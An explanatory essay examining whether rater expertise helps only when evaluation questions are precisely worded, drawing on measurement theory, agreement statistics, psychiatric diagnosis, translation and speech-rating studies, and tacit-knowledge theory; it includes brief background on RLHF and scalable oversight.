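# Does rater expertise help only when the evaluation question is precisely specified?

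## What it means for expertise to depend on the question

Many institutions rely on raters, who are people or AI systems that judge items. Radiologists read scans, examiners mark scripts, and annotators compare the outputs of language models. Employers usually choose raters for their expertise, meaning the ability to judge a stated property of an item correctly. They often take less care over the wording of the question. Many people suspect that this wastes the expertise, because a skilled rater who does not know exactly what to judge may do no better than an unskilled one.

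Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to use a hypothetical painkiller, which is licensed for adults at no more than 1 gram at a time and 4 grams in 24 hours. The chatbot recommends 1 gram every four hours for as long as the pain lasts, explains in friendly terms how the drug works, and suggests seeing a doctor after three days. A layperson and a doctor both rate the answer from 1 to 5 on the question "Is this a good answer?" The layperson gives it 5 because it is clear and kind. The doctor's score depends on what the doctor takes "good" to mean. It might be 1 if "good" means safe, or 4 if it means well explained. Both are then asked, "Does it recommend a dose above the licensed maximum?" One gram every four hours is 6 grams a day, so the doctor, who knows the limit, says yes, while the layperson has to guess.

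In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 nonexperts rated medical responses and could not effectively tell a doctor's from an AI system's. This finding does not establish whether a better-worded question would have helped them, or helped doctors more.

### What to judge and how to judge it

The target is the property a rater has to judge. A question is vague when competent raters can reasonably interpret it as being about different targets, as they can with "good". The procedure is the set of rules for reaching the judgement, such as a checklist or a scoring table. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make much the same distinction for the evaluation of generative AI, borrowing it from measurement theory in the social sciences. They use "systematization" for specifying what to measure and "operationalization" for specifying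 how, through means such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules. They object that machine-learning researchers often go straight to operationalization. For example, two popular benchmarks of stereotyping relied on crowdworkers but defined a stereotype only in general terms, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

Physicists and engineers call the target of a measurement the *measurand*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". Limited detail in the definition of a measurand creates what JCGM calls "definitional uncertainty", which sets a practical minimum for the uncertainty of any measurement of it. A better thermometer does not help someone who has not decided whether "the temperature of the room" means the air by the window or the air by the stove.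 The claim about raters rests on the same intuition, with expertise in place of the thermometer. The analogy is imperfect because a doctor, unlike a thermometer, can often guess what the person asking meant.

Target and procedure can be precise or loose in any combination:

- "Does the answer allow more than 4 grams in 24 hours? Add up every dose it permits and compare the total with the leaflet." Both are precise.
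- "Would a biopsy of this shadow find cancer?" The target is precise, but a radiologist who may decide in any way has a loose procedure.
- "Score the answer's quality: one point each for a greeting, a citation, brevity under 200 words and advice to see a doctor." The rules are exact and nobody has said what quality is.
- "Is this a good answer?" Both are loose.

A long definition can still be imprecise. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors rate answers to 70 real drug queries, some written by physicians and some by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long out of date. Their definition of "quality of information" lists eight aspects, including completeness and parsimony, but gives no weights. Two raters could apply it faithfully and still disagree about a thorough but wordy answer.

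A precise target can make expertise more valuable by giving the question an answer that the doctor can get right, but a precise procedure may reduce that advantage by helping a layperson reach the same answer. In this case, anyone who can add up the doses and read the leaflet will see that 6 grams is too much.

### The claim as a two-by-two table

To test the claim, a researcher would have experts and novices rate the same kind of items, some under vague wording and some under precise wording. The researcher would need to score every rating against what the person asking the question meant to measure, because otherwise there would be no way to tell which answers to the vague question were correct. Here are invented figures for the percentage of correct ratings.

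| | Vague wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 90% |
| Novice | 60% | 65% |
| Expert advantage | 0 points | 25 points |

The claim is about the bottom row. It depends on the interaction, which is the expert advantage under precise wording minus the expert advantage under vague wording, here 25 − 0 = 25 points. Experts may also beat novices overall, and everyone may do better with clearer wording, but neither fact would show whether the claim is true.

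The strong form of the claim is that experts have an advantage when the question is worded precisely and none when it is worded vaguely. The reasoning is that skill at judging one target doesn't help a rater who is judging a different one. A simple probability model of rating can make this reasoning exact. The weak form is only that vague wording reduces the experts' advantage. Different results would refute each form.

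| Expert and novice, vague | Expert and novice, precise | Interaction | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 90% and 65% | +15 | false | survives |
| 80% and 60% | 90% and 70% | 0 | false | false |
| 80% and 60% | 90% and 90% | −20 | false | false |

The last row shows the opposite pattern, in which expertise helps only when the question is vague. This is roughly what one would expect if experts can guess what a vague question is meant to ask, and the precise version comes with a leaflet and a simple calculation that non-experts can also use.

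The weak form also depends on the scale. Suppose that when vague wording is made precise, experts go from 80% to 95% correct and novices from 60% to 85%. The expert advantage halves in percentage points, from 20 to 10. But the ratio of experts' odds of being right to novices' odds rises from about 2.7 (4 to 1 versus 1.5 to 1) to about 3.4 (19 to 1 versus 5.7 to 1). Anyone who asserts the weak form therefore has to say which scale they mean. The strong form doesn't have this problem, because if experts and novices are equally accurate, the advantage is zero on any scale. However, a study may find no gap only because it was too small to detect one.

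Few experiments compare experts and non-experts on both precise and vague questions. Borin (2022), in *All that glitters*, a critique of how language researchers label their data, notes that the main meta-study of annotator agreement had not addressed whether a complicated annotation scheme affects experts and non-experts differently. Even that comparison would only cover the procedure raters follow, and whether the effect of expertise depends on how precisely the target of the judgment is specified is a further question.

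More often, a study asks experts and laypeople different questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave five physicians and ten laypeople the answers of three chatbots to 30 patient questions. The physicians' scores clearly separated the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three about equally. But the physicians scored matters such as medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Medical training may therefore not explain the difference, since physicians might also have found all three chatbots equally easy to understand.

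### Agreement is not accuracy

Accuracy is how often a rating matches a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. A biopsy result is a strong reference standard, but a senior examiner's mark is weaker because it is itself a rating. A marker who shares the senior examiner's habits will look accurate for that reason alone. Reference standards are often expensive or missing, so many studies instead report agreement, which is how often raters give the same answer.

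Raw agreement overstates how reliable raters are when one answer is much more common than the other. If two doctors check 100 chatbot answers for excessive doses and both nearly always say "no", they will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Doctor B: yes | Doctor B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: yes | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Doctor A: no | 5 | 80 | 85 |
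| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each says yes 15% of the time, and two people answering independently at that rate would agree by chance on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the answers. Kappa is the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the raters actually cover:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

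Had the doctors agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes, with the same ten disagreements split evenly, kappa would have been 0.80.

Real figures show the same discount for chance agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether models' answers were correct agreed 84.1% of the time on average, for a mean kappa of 0.61. The gap between the two measures was largest for two models that were seldom right. Agreement also varies with the question, even when the raters stay the same. These physicians' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can be used with graded scales and more than two raters, was 0.60 on correctness and only 0.21 on how difficult a question was. *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal-health assistant, reports a similar drop among three medical professionals, from a weighted kappa of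 0.45 on correctness to 0.14 on the quality of communication. *MATRI* attributes this to the subjectivity of tone and clarity, but a loosely defined criterion would also lower the figure, and kappa cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items rather than from noise or differences between raters. It is easy to misread for two reasons. First, it rises when the items vary more. Meadows and Billington (2005) point out in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* that an IQ test is more reliable for a random sample of adults than for rocket scientists. Second, some versions measure the reliability of a panel's average score, which rises with the number of raters. If rater differences and noise together have three times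 the variance of the items, the correlation is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 for one rater, 1/(1 + 3/5) ≈ 0.63 for the average of five, and 0.77 for the average of ten. Afolabi and colleagues used a panel-average version, so their ten laypeople could have matched the five physicians even if they were noisier individually.

These statistics can't detect a misreading that all the raters share. In the dose question, "a dose above the licensed maximum" could refer to the single dose or the day's total. The hospital cares about the day's total. Suppose that among 100 answers, 10 exceed both limits and 20 exceed only the daily one. If both doctors check single doses, they flag the same 10 answers and pass the other 90. Their kappa is 1, but they have missed 20 of the 30 dangerous answers. Borin makes the same point with a thought experiment in which naive annotators receive an annotation manual that is explicit,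 clear and false. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, note that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

Experts can agree far more on a vague question than on a more precise one. In the drug-query study, Krichevsky and colleagues found that the doctors' ratings had an alpha of 0.94 on "Which response do you think is better?" but 0.49 on whether a response contained factually wrong information. Part of the reason may be that all three doctors recognised the chatbot's answers almost every time, so they could have agreed about who wrote the answer as much as about its merits. The question about wrong facts was also less precise than it looks, because the doctors' comments showed that they had sometimes counted an omission as an error.

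Skilled people can also disagree because they are judging different things. Meadows and Billington describe studies from 1912 and 1913 in which Starch and Elliott had teachers mark the same scripts. Starch and Elliott expected marks to vary less in mathematics than in English, but the mathematics marks varied more. They attributed this to some teachers taking the script's untidiness into account while others ignored it.

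### Why years of experience are a poor stand-in for skill

Most studies of "expert" raters never measure skill and instead go by credentials or years in the job. In medicine, years in the job are a poor guide to skill. Choudhry and colleagues (2005), in *Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care*, found one study, 2% of the total, in which performance rose with years in practice on every outcome. They concluded that longer-serving physicians may be at risk of giving worse care. Later evidence is mixed. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 observational studies and found that older surgeons generally had lower patient mortality, while the limited data on non-surgical care tended to favour younger physicians. Both reviews concern treating patients, which is a different task from rating answers.

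A doctor's years of experience combine several factors that can affect expertise in opposite ways. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists possible declines in memory, time since training, changes in standards since then, accumulated practice, and specialisation that narrows what a doctor knows. These factors increase together, and researchers can rarely separate them.

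Experience can also change how strict a rater is without making the rater more discerning. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, physicians who had led research were better at spotting overstated conclusions, but they tended to be too harsh on abstracts that overstated nothing. The same uncertainty applies to the drug-query study, where raters with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience reported factual errors in 32, 23 and 39 of the 70 chatbot answers respectively. The count does not rise steadily with experience, and without a reference standard for the errors, the specialist's 39 could reflect either greater skill at finding errors or a stricter view of what counts as one. A fairer test of skill would use items with known answers and count misses and false alarms separately.

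### Raters in the training of AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human judgements of its outputs. Typically, raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high predicted scores. The reward model applies the raters' idea of "better" to responses that no person has seen. If most raters take a confident tone for a sign of quality, training will favour confident-sounding responses.

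Scalable oversight aims to let limited overseers judge work they could not reliably judge unaided, such as a long program or a proof beyond their own mathematics. Proposals include having AI systems debate in front of the overseer and breaking a task into smaller pieces. Each still requires an overseer, human or AI, to answer a question about an item, and designers must choose between paying for better overseers and working on better questions. If expertise helps only when the question is precisely specified, hiring experts is no use until someone has specified it. Otherwise, hiring an expert may be the cheapest way to handle a question that nobody has yet managed to specify.

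## The view that skill shows only when the question is precise

A rater has to interpret a question before answering it. People who hold this view think expertise mostly helps with answering, so it is wasted when the rater misinterprets the question.

### A model of misreading

Suppose a question has an intended reading, which is the one its author had in mind, and a rater takes that reading with probability p. The rater is then correct with probability a, which measures skill at judging the target. A rater who takes some other reading can still match the target, either by luck or because the two readings often call for the same answer. Let c be the probability of that. Then:

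accuracy = pa + (1 − p)c

If experts and novices have the same p and the same c, the part containing c cancels out when one subtracts the novice's accuracy from the expert's:

expert advantage = p × (expert's a − novice's a)

Suppose experts have a = 0.95 and novices have a = 0.70 on a yes-or-no question, and anyone who misreads it has an even chance of being right, so c = 0.5.

| Chance of taking the intended reading (p) | Expert | Novice | Expert advantage |
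|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| 0.4 | 68% | 58% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The experts' advantage shrinks in proportion to p and reaches zero only when nobody takes the intended reading. Few real questions are that vague. For example, some doctors will take "Is this a good answer?" to be about safety. The model therefore supports the claim that vagueness reduces the experts' advantage, but not the stronger claim that it removes it. The same holds if we measure the advantage in odds instead of percentage points. The ratio of the expert's odds of being right to the novice's falls from about 8.1 at p = 1 to about 1.5 at p = 0.4.

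The model may also explain why the strong form seems plausible. A study needs roughly 35 independent ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point advantage at the usual 5% significance level, and about 360 from each group to have the same chance of detecting the 10-point advantage. A small study with vague wording will often find no significant difference between experts and novices, and its readers may conclude that there is none.

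Both simplifying assumptions are open to challenge. Experts may have a higher p, because they can sometimes infer what the author of a vague question meant. They may also have a higher c. A skilled rater who misreads a question is better at answering the misread version, and this helps whenever the two readings usually agree. Suppose the correct answers under the two readings coincide for a share r of the items. For a yes-or-no question on which the rater is equally skilled under either reading:

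c = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

With r = 0.8 and p = 0.4, experts score about 84% and novices about 65%, an advantage of 19 points instead of 10. If r is below 0.5, however, skill lowers the score of a rater who misreads the question, because the correct answer to the misread question is usually wrong for the intended one. At p = 0.4, the expert advantage disappears when r is one in six. The strong form of the view can therefore hold even when some raters understand the question, but only if the rival reading nearly always gives the opposite answer.

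### Why adding raters does not remove a shared misreading

A majority vote among raters works well against mistakes they make independently. Novices who understand the question and have a = 0.70 reach 78% accuracy as a panel of three and 92% as a panel of eleven.

Voting doesn't correct a misreading that every rater shares. In the earlier hospital example, the hospital cares about the day's total dose, and 20 of the 100 chatbot answers exceed only the daily limit. A rater who checks single doses without error gets those 20 wrong and the other 80 right. A vote among a thousand such raters gives the same result.

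If raters are split between the two readings, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater. Suppose 40% of these flawless raters check the daily total and 60% check single doses. A rater picked at random is right 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 80% = 88% of the time. In a large panel, the single-dose checkers nearly always win the vote, so the panel passes all 20 contested answers and scores 80%.

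Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) ran into a misreading of this kind in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Students labelled each sentence of German restaurant reviews with the topics it judged, such as food or service, and the feeling expressed about each. When a sentence did not mention a topic, two students marked that topic "neutral" instead of leaving it blank, despite written guidelines and an instructional video. In two of the five batches, agreement between students fell to about 51%, compared with 82% to 85% in the others. Three students labelled each batch and the majority decided, so two who shared the mistake could outvote the third.

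### Annotation guidelines and diagnostic criteria

Researchers who label language data put this view into practice. They write guidelines, have two people label a batch independently, discuss the disagreements, rewrite the guidelines and move to the next batch. When competent annotators disagree, the researchers first look for a fault in the guidelines. Donhauser and colleagues built their reference labels this way, with two experienced annotators and 924 sentences. In a harder version of the task, the annotators also had to mark the exact words that named the topic. Their disagreements led to new rules on matters such as job titles and national foods, and agreement rose from 63% in the first batch to 77% in the last. Better rules probably account for some of the rise, but the two annotators were also getting to know each other's habits.

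Psychiatrists reached a similar position after finding that they often disagreed on diagnoses. In 1962, *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* reported that pairs of psychiatrists had independently examined 153 patients, using the standard list of diagnoses. They agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of the patients, a higher rate than in comparable studies. When both psychiatrists were certain, they agreed 81% of the time. They were trained specialists, so a lack of expertise was unlikely to explain the disagreement.

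Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) explained that psychiatrists use a diagnosis to communicate about a patient's symptoms, the cause and likely course of the illness, and its treatment. A diagnosis that changes with the psychiatrist cannot communicate any of this well, so they wrote that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid".

The remedy was operational criteria, which state what has to be true of a patient for a diagnosis to apply. Spitzer led the work on DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which introduced such criteria throughout. In the current edition, major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Such a rule defines both what psychiatrists are judging and how to judge it, because having the disorder means meeting the criteria. Psychiatrists who apply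 it correctly to the same facts will therefore agree. As Spitzer and Fleiss recognised, this agreement does not establish that the category predicts anything about the patient's illness or treatment.

More than thirty years later, the association ran field trials for DSM-5 in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient. Before the results came out, the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed treating kappas from 0.2 to 0.4 as "acceptable". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, pointed out that psychiatric researchers had traditionally considered anything below 0.4 poor. The trials then produced a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, but only 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

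These figures are a problem for the view that precise criteria make experts agree. A defender can reply that patients tell different clinicians different things, or that the criteria still contain loose phrases such as "clinically significant distress". But the second reply makes the view impossible to test if every disagreement among experts is taken as proof that some vagueness remains, so researchers have to decide which wording is precise before they see the ratings.

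A lower kappa for one edition of the manual than for another may not mean that its wording is vaguer. *Kappa and base rates* explains that kappa also falls when a diagnosis misses many ill patients or wrongly includes many well ones. None of these studies included novices, so they can show at most whether precise criteria help experts agree with one another.

### Translators with and without a list of errors

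Machine translation offers a more direct comparison. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated English to German and Chinese to English translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, two or three by humans and the rest by machines.

Some raters scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6. A 6 meant "Perfect Meaning and Grammar" and a 4 meant that the translation kept most of the meaning and had few grammar mistakes. This scale combines meaning and grammar but gives no rule for scoring a translation that has one without the other. Other raters highlighted each error and chose its type and severity from a list with short definitions. A major error, such as a mistranslation that could mislead the reader, added 5 points. A minor error added 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerned only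 punctuation. On this scale, where 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst score, a segment with one major mistranslation, one slightly awkward phrase and one misplaced quotation mark would score 6.1.

| | Scale from 0 to 6 | Marking defined errors |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | Every human translation above every machine | Every human translation above every machine, by a wider margin |
| Crowd workers | Some machines above some human translations | Not tried |

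One human translator had deliberately paraphrased as much as possible when translating into German. The crowd workers ranked this translation fifth of ten, behind two machine translations, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

This result counts against the strong form of the claim, because professionals had a clear advantage even on the looser scale, at least if the human translations really were better. It leaves the weak form undecided. Nobody asked crowd workers to mark errors, so we cannot compare the professionals' advantage on the scale with their advantage in error marking. The error list made professionals more consistent. When the team sorted the error scores into seven bands to match the seven-point scale, average agreement between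 raters was 0.58 for error marking and 0.30 for the scale in German, and 0.41 and 0.17 in Chinese to English. Crowd workers might have gained as much from the list, or more.

The team judged everyone else against the professionals' error scores, which is partly circular. Professionals using the scale may match those scores because they share training and tastes with the people who produced them. The team added to the problem by choosing penalty weights that also matched the professionals' ranking on the scale. If ordinary readers care more about easy reading than professionals do, the crowd workers may have been competently judging a different quality.

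The error list was also less precise than it looks. Freitag and colleagues kept the instructions short because their raters were experienced, and left questions such as whether a German translator should convert inches to centimetres to the raters' judgement. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) used a different method to calculate agreement on the 2020 English–German error annotations and found a kappa of only 0.21 for segments. The paper lists disagreement about where an error begins and ends, and ambiguous error types, as possible reasons why agreement is usually low in this kind of work. Professionals can apparently agree on roughly how bad a translation is while disagreeing about exactly what is wrong with it.

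Later work has only partly filled the missing cell. *IndicMT Eval* (2022), a study of translation into Indian languages, describes a pilot in which crowd workers marked errors. Their annotations were too inconsistent to use, so the researchers hired language experts with translation experience, who did better. The weak form predicts this result, but the pilot cannot confirm it because it had no matched comparison on a vaguer question.

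*Error Span Annotation* (2024) suggests the opposite. It tested a simpler method in which annotators mark errors and their severity, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. The results were comparable to those from the full error list, took less time to produce and did not require highly trained annotators, although one of the groups was already experienced. The paper also found that the original WMT annotators had marked seven times as many errors per segment as a new group using the full list, and attributed this mainly to differences between the annotators. Evidently, sharing definitions had not led the two groups to agree on what was worth marking.

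### Longer instructions and better ones

An experiment on medical images comes close to the full two-by-two design. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 156 annotators from four professional labelling companies and 708 crowd workers outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Each image came with one of three sets of instructions: a minimal text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The team scored each outline's overlap with a high-quality reference from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match) and counted a score of 0 as a severe error.

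In a separate survey, professional annotators had named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration, and expected fuller text to help. The longer text made no significant difference, but adding pictures did, with a typical reduction in severe errors of about a third across the five groups.

Professionals did better under all three sets of instructions. Other things being equal, their odds of a severe error were less than a tenth of the crowd workers'. With the minimal text instructions, the median overlap score was 0.93 for a typical company and 0.67 for the crowd workers. This large advantage with the least detailed instructions is also evidence against the strong form of the view.

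Whether the results support the weak form depends on the measure. Adding pictures to the instructions reduced severe errors by 34% at a typical company and by 14% among crowd workers, so on this measure better instructions helped the more skilled group more. But the pictures raised the median overlap by about 2% for professionals and 20% for crowd workers, which would cut the professionals' lead from 26 points to about 14. Professionals already scored 0.93 and had little room to improve, which may explain much of the difference.

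The experiment is also an imperfect test of expertise. The professionals were full-time labellers, not surgeons, and had fewer years of labelling experience than the crowd workers. Some of the professionals' advantage probably came from better working conditions, since low pay encourages crowd workers to hurry. Even the minimal instructions defined what counted as an instrument, so the instructions differed more in how well they explained difficult cases than in how they defined the target.

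### What ninety-six annotation studies found

In *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, Bayerl and Paul (2011) combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies. Annotators in these studies chose the dictionary sense of a word, transcribed speech sounds, or marked features such as stress and intonation.

Trained annotators agreed 81% of the time on average, compared with 70% for untrained annotators and 86% for those with intensive training. Experts and novices both agreed 81% of the time overall, but most of the "novices" were linguistics students, who already knew a good deal, so this result may not show that instructions can replace expertise. In word-sense work, experts agreed 88% of the time and novices 73%.

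On intonation and stress, experts agreed with each other 87% of the time, and so did novices, but agreement in mixed groups was only 78%. The experts seem to have consistently interpreted the task one way and the novices another. If so, at least one group was judging something other than the target, but we can't tell which from the agreement within each group.

Bayerl and Paul also found that agreement fell as the number of categories rose. Part of the drop occurs because people choosing among more options agree less often by chance, and the percentages do not correct for that. Still, the finding is a reason not to equate precision with detail. Splitting one category into five makes the labels more specific but also gives annotators new boundaries to disagree about.

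These comparisons are between studies, so the studies that trained their annotators may have differed in other ways. The analysis also could not separate expertise from training. Bayerl and Paul cite one experiment that came closer, in which raters judged how nasal a speaker sounded. Highly experienced raters, with or without training, were more reliable than inexperienced raters who had been trained.

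Practice under a fixed set of definitions may also benefit experts more than non-experts. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) trained 25 people, including psychologists, communication experts, parents, teachers and adolescents, to recognise 20 techniques of social influence in written dialogues. They labelled 150 dialogues, then 871 others, then the original 150 again. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. Both changes were small, and the overall change was not statistically significant.

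The same annotators were much more consistent on some techniques than on others. When they relabelled, they kept 75% of their labels for "door-in-the-face", in which someone makes a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable, but only 41% for "liking". Markiewicz and colleagues note that the most stable techniques had clear behavioural markers. That fits the idea that raters are more consistent when the target is precise, although they don't report whether precision helped the experts more.

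Even when the question is precise, skill helps only if the task is hard enough to require it. Donhauser and colleagues trained the same language model on labels from different groups, all of whom had detailed written guidelines, and tested it against the reference labels. When annotators only had to choose topics and feelings, the model scored 86.4 with an expert's labels and 85.6 with crowd workers' labels. When they also had to mark the exact words, it scored 71.5 and 65.5. The expert's advantage therefore grew from less than one point to six on the harder task. Some of this advantage may reflect familiarity with the dataset, because the expert had helped to produce the original version and was revising existing labels.

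### Changing the question changes the winner

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, showed that ratings can depend heavily on a few words of instruction. They asked four separate groups of native English speakers in the United States to rate the same recordings from three text-to-speech systems on a scale of 1 to 5. Only the instructions differed between groups.

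| Instruction | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How natural is it? (one-word labels for the scores) | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 |
| How natural is it? (a description of each score) | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 |
| How distorted is it? (a higher score means less distortion) | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 |
| How natural is it, considering fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise? | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 |

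VITS came first by a wide margin when raters judged distortion, and last when they judged naturalness with a list of things to consider. Its 0.01-point deficit to FastSpeech2 in the last row is negligible, but its fall from above Tacotron2 to below it is harder to dismiss. A developer who asked only whether the speech was "good" could have received any of these rankings, depending on how the raters interpreted the word.

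Each group apparently had only nine raters, so some of the variation may come from the people and not the wording. In interviews, the raters with the shortest instructions said they had considered mostly the same things as those on the long list, yet they ranked the systems differently from the group given that list. There is no correct ranking to compare the results with. The experiment shows that instructions can change the outcome, but it did not vary the raters' skill, so it cannot show whether better instructions would have made skill more valuable.

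Another part of the same work varied rater skill but kept the question "How natural is it?" and its description of each score. Crowd workers with good records on the platform gave VITS and real human recordings the same average score, 3.74, and put FastSpeech2 slightly ahead of Tacotron2. Chiang and colleagues then asked 90 such workers to pick the more natural of a human and a synthetic recording, and kept the 29 who chose the human one more than 70% of the time. These raters scored the human recordings at 4.16 and VITS at 3.96, and put Tacotron2 well ahead of FastSpeech2. Selecting better listeners therefore changed the ranking and widened the differences, even though the fairly vague question stayed the same. But the listening test also favored people who took "natural" to mean "like a human", as the researchers did, so it may have raised p as well as a in the model.

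## The view that experts supply the missing standard themselves

If a hospital's safety team asks a doctor "Is this a good answer?", the doctor will probably realise that the team is worried about harm. A layperson is less able to infer this and may reward a friendly tone. Some people think this is typical, because part of being skilled in a field is knowing what its members mean by vague questions. If so, experts should have their biggest advantage when the wording is vague, and detailed rules should mainly help novices, who have no standard of their own to apply.

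### When experts are better at understanding the question

In the model of misreading, experts and novices had the same chance p of taking the intended reading. Suppose instead that experts take the intended reading of a vague question 80% of the time and novices 40%. As before, a is 0.95 for experts and 0.70 for novices, and c is 0.5.

expert accuracy = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86

novice accuracy = 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58

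Experts now lead by 28 points, compared with 25 when the question is precise and everyone understands it. Some of this lead comes from judging the target better and some from understanding the question better:

expert advantage = novice's p × (expert's a − novice's a) + (expert's p − novice's p) × (expert's a − c)

Here the first part is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 points, and the second is 0.4 × 0.45, or 18 points. Precise wording raises the first part to 25 points and eliminates the second.

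If raters then get a detailed procedure, with the leaflet and an instruction to add up the doses, the novices' accuracy rises to 90% and the experts' stays at 95%.

| | Expert | Novice | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | 86% | 58% | 28 | 4.4 |
| Precise question | 95% | 70% | 25 | 8.1 |
| Precise question and detailed procedure | 95% | 90% | 5 | 2.1 |

The procedure shrinks the experts' advantage whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. Precise wording alone has a much less certain effect. It narrows the gap slightly in percentage points but widens it in odds. Even the narrowing in percentage points occurs only if experts given the vague wording choose the intended reading more than about 73% of the time, with the other figures unchanged.

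Experts may also fail to reach that level, because skill at judging doses does not make someone good at guessing what a stranger wants to know. A pharmacist who is told that a leaflet should be "clear" might check it for errors when the publisher only wanted to know whether patients could follow it. Even if experts understand vague questions better than novices, precise wording still raises their accuracy from 86% to 95%. An institution that cannot word its question precisely therefore has a reason to hire experts, but the view does not justify leaving the question vague.

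### Knowing more than one can tell

An expert who has a standard in mind could in principle write it down for a novice. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Michael Polanyi gave a reason why this often fails, which is that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe the face well enough for a stranger to do it.

In a 1962 article, Polanyi argued that we rely on many details without attending to them, because we are attending to the whole they make up. Someone who focuses only on one detail destroys its meaning, much as a reader who stares at single letters loses track of the sentence. If this is right, a detailed procedure could make an expert worse at judging. An examiner who has to count the quotations in an essay may stop noticing whether its argument works.

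Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, made a similar argument about training. They wrote it under a US Air Force contract, and many of their examples are about pilots. A novice pilot follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as an instrument reading. With practice, the pilot learns to recognise conditions such as "verging on stall", which an instructor has to teach through examples. An expert pilot responds to the whole situation without consciously applying a principle, and flies worse after suddenly stopping to think about the controls. Dreyfus and Dreyfus therefore warned that a sophisticated training aid could improve performance at one stage while keeping the student from reaching the next, or could push the student back to an earlier one.

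The theory also implies that some detailed instructions will not help novices. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, distinguishes rules from what Polanyi called maxims, which help only people who already understand the field. "Attack a weakened king's side" is a maxim, because a chess beginner cannot tell when the king's side is weak. Instructions to raters contain many maxims. "Reward sustained analysis" is little help to a marker who cannot recognise analysis, whereas anyone can follow a rule such as "add up the doses". A long list of maxims might even widen the gap between experts and novices.

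The evidence for this theory is mostly descriptive. Dreyfus and Dreyfus relied on performers' accounts of learning a skill, instruction manuals, and interviews with pilots, and they distrusted laboratory experiments. They cited research on judges who followed published guidelines when setting bail in a laboratory, but in court relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers. This research shows that experienced people depart from rules, but not that they decide better when they do. In a demonstration that Dreyfus describes, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that strong players can do without much conscious analysis.

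But chess and landing an aeroplane both have clear aims. These examples support giving experts a loose procedure when the target is precise. They provide little evidence about whether experts can work out the target of a vague question, and the 28-point gap in the model depends on whether they can.

### Teachers who scored speech without a rubric

In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis asked 20 experienced teachers of English to score recorded answers from the speaking part of the TOEFL, a widely used English test. Each teacher scored 100 answers in each of four sessions. Before the first session they received some example answers with scores, but no rubric or training. Their severity and internal consistency were already typical of raters in working language tests.

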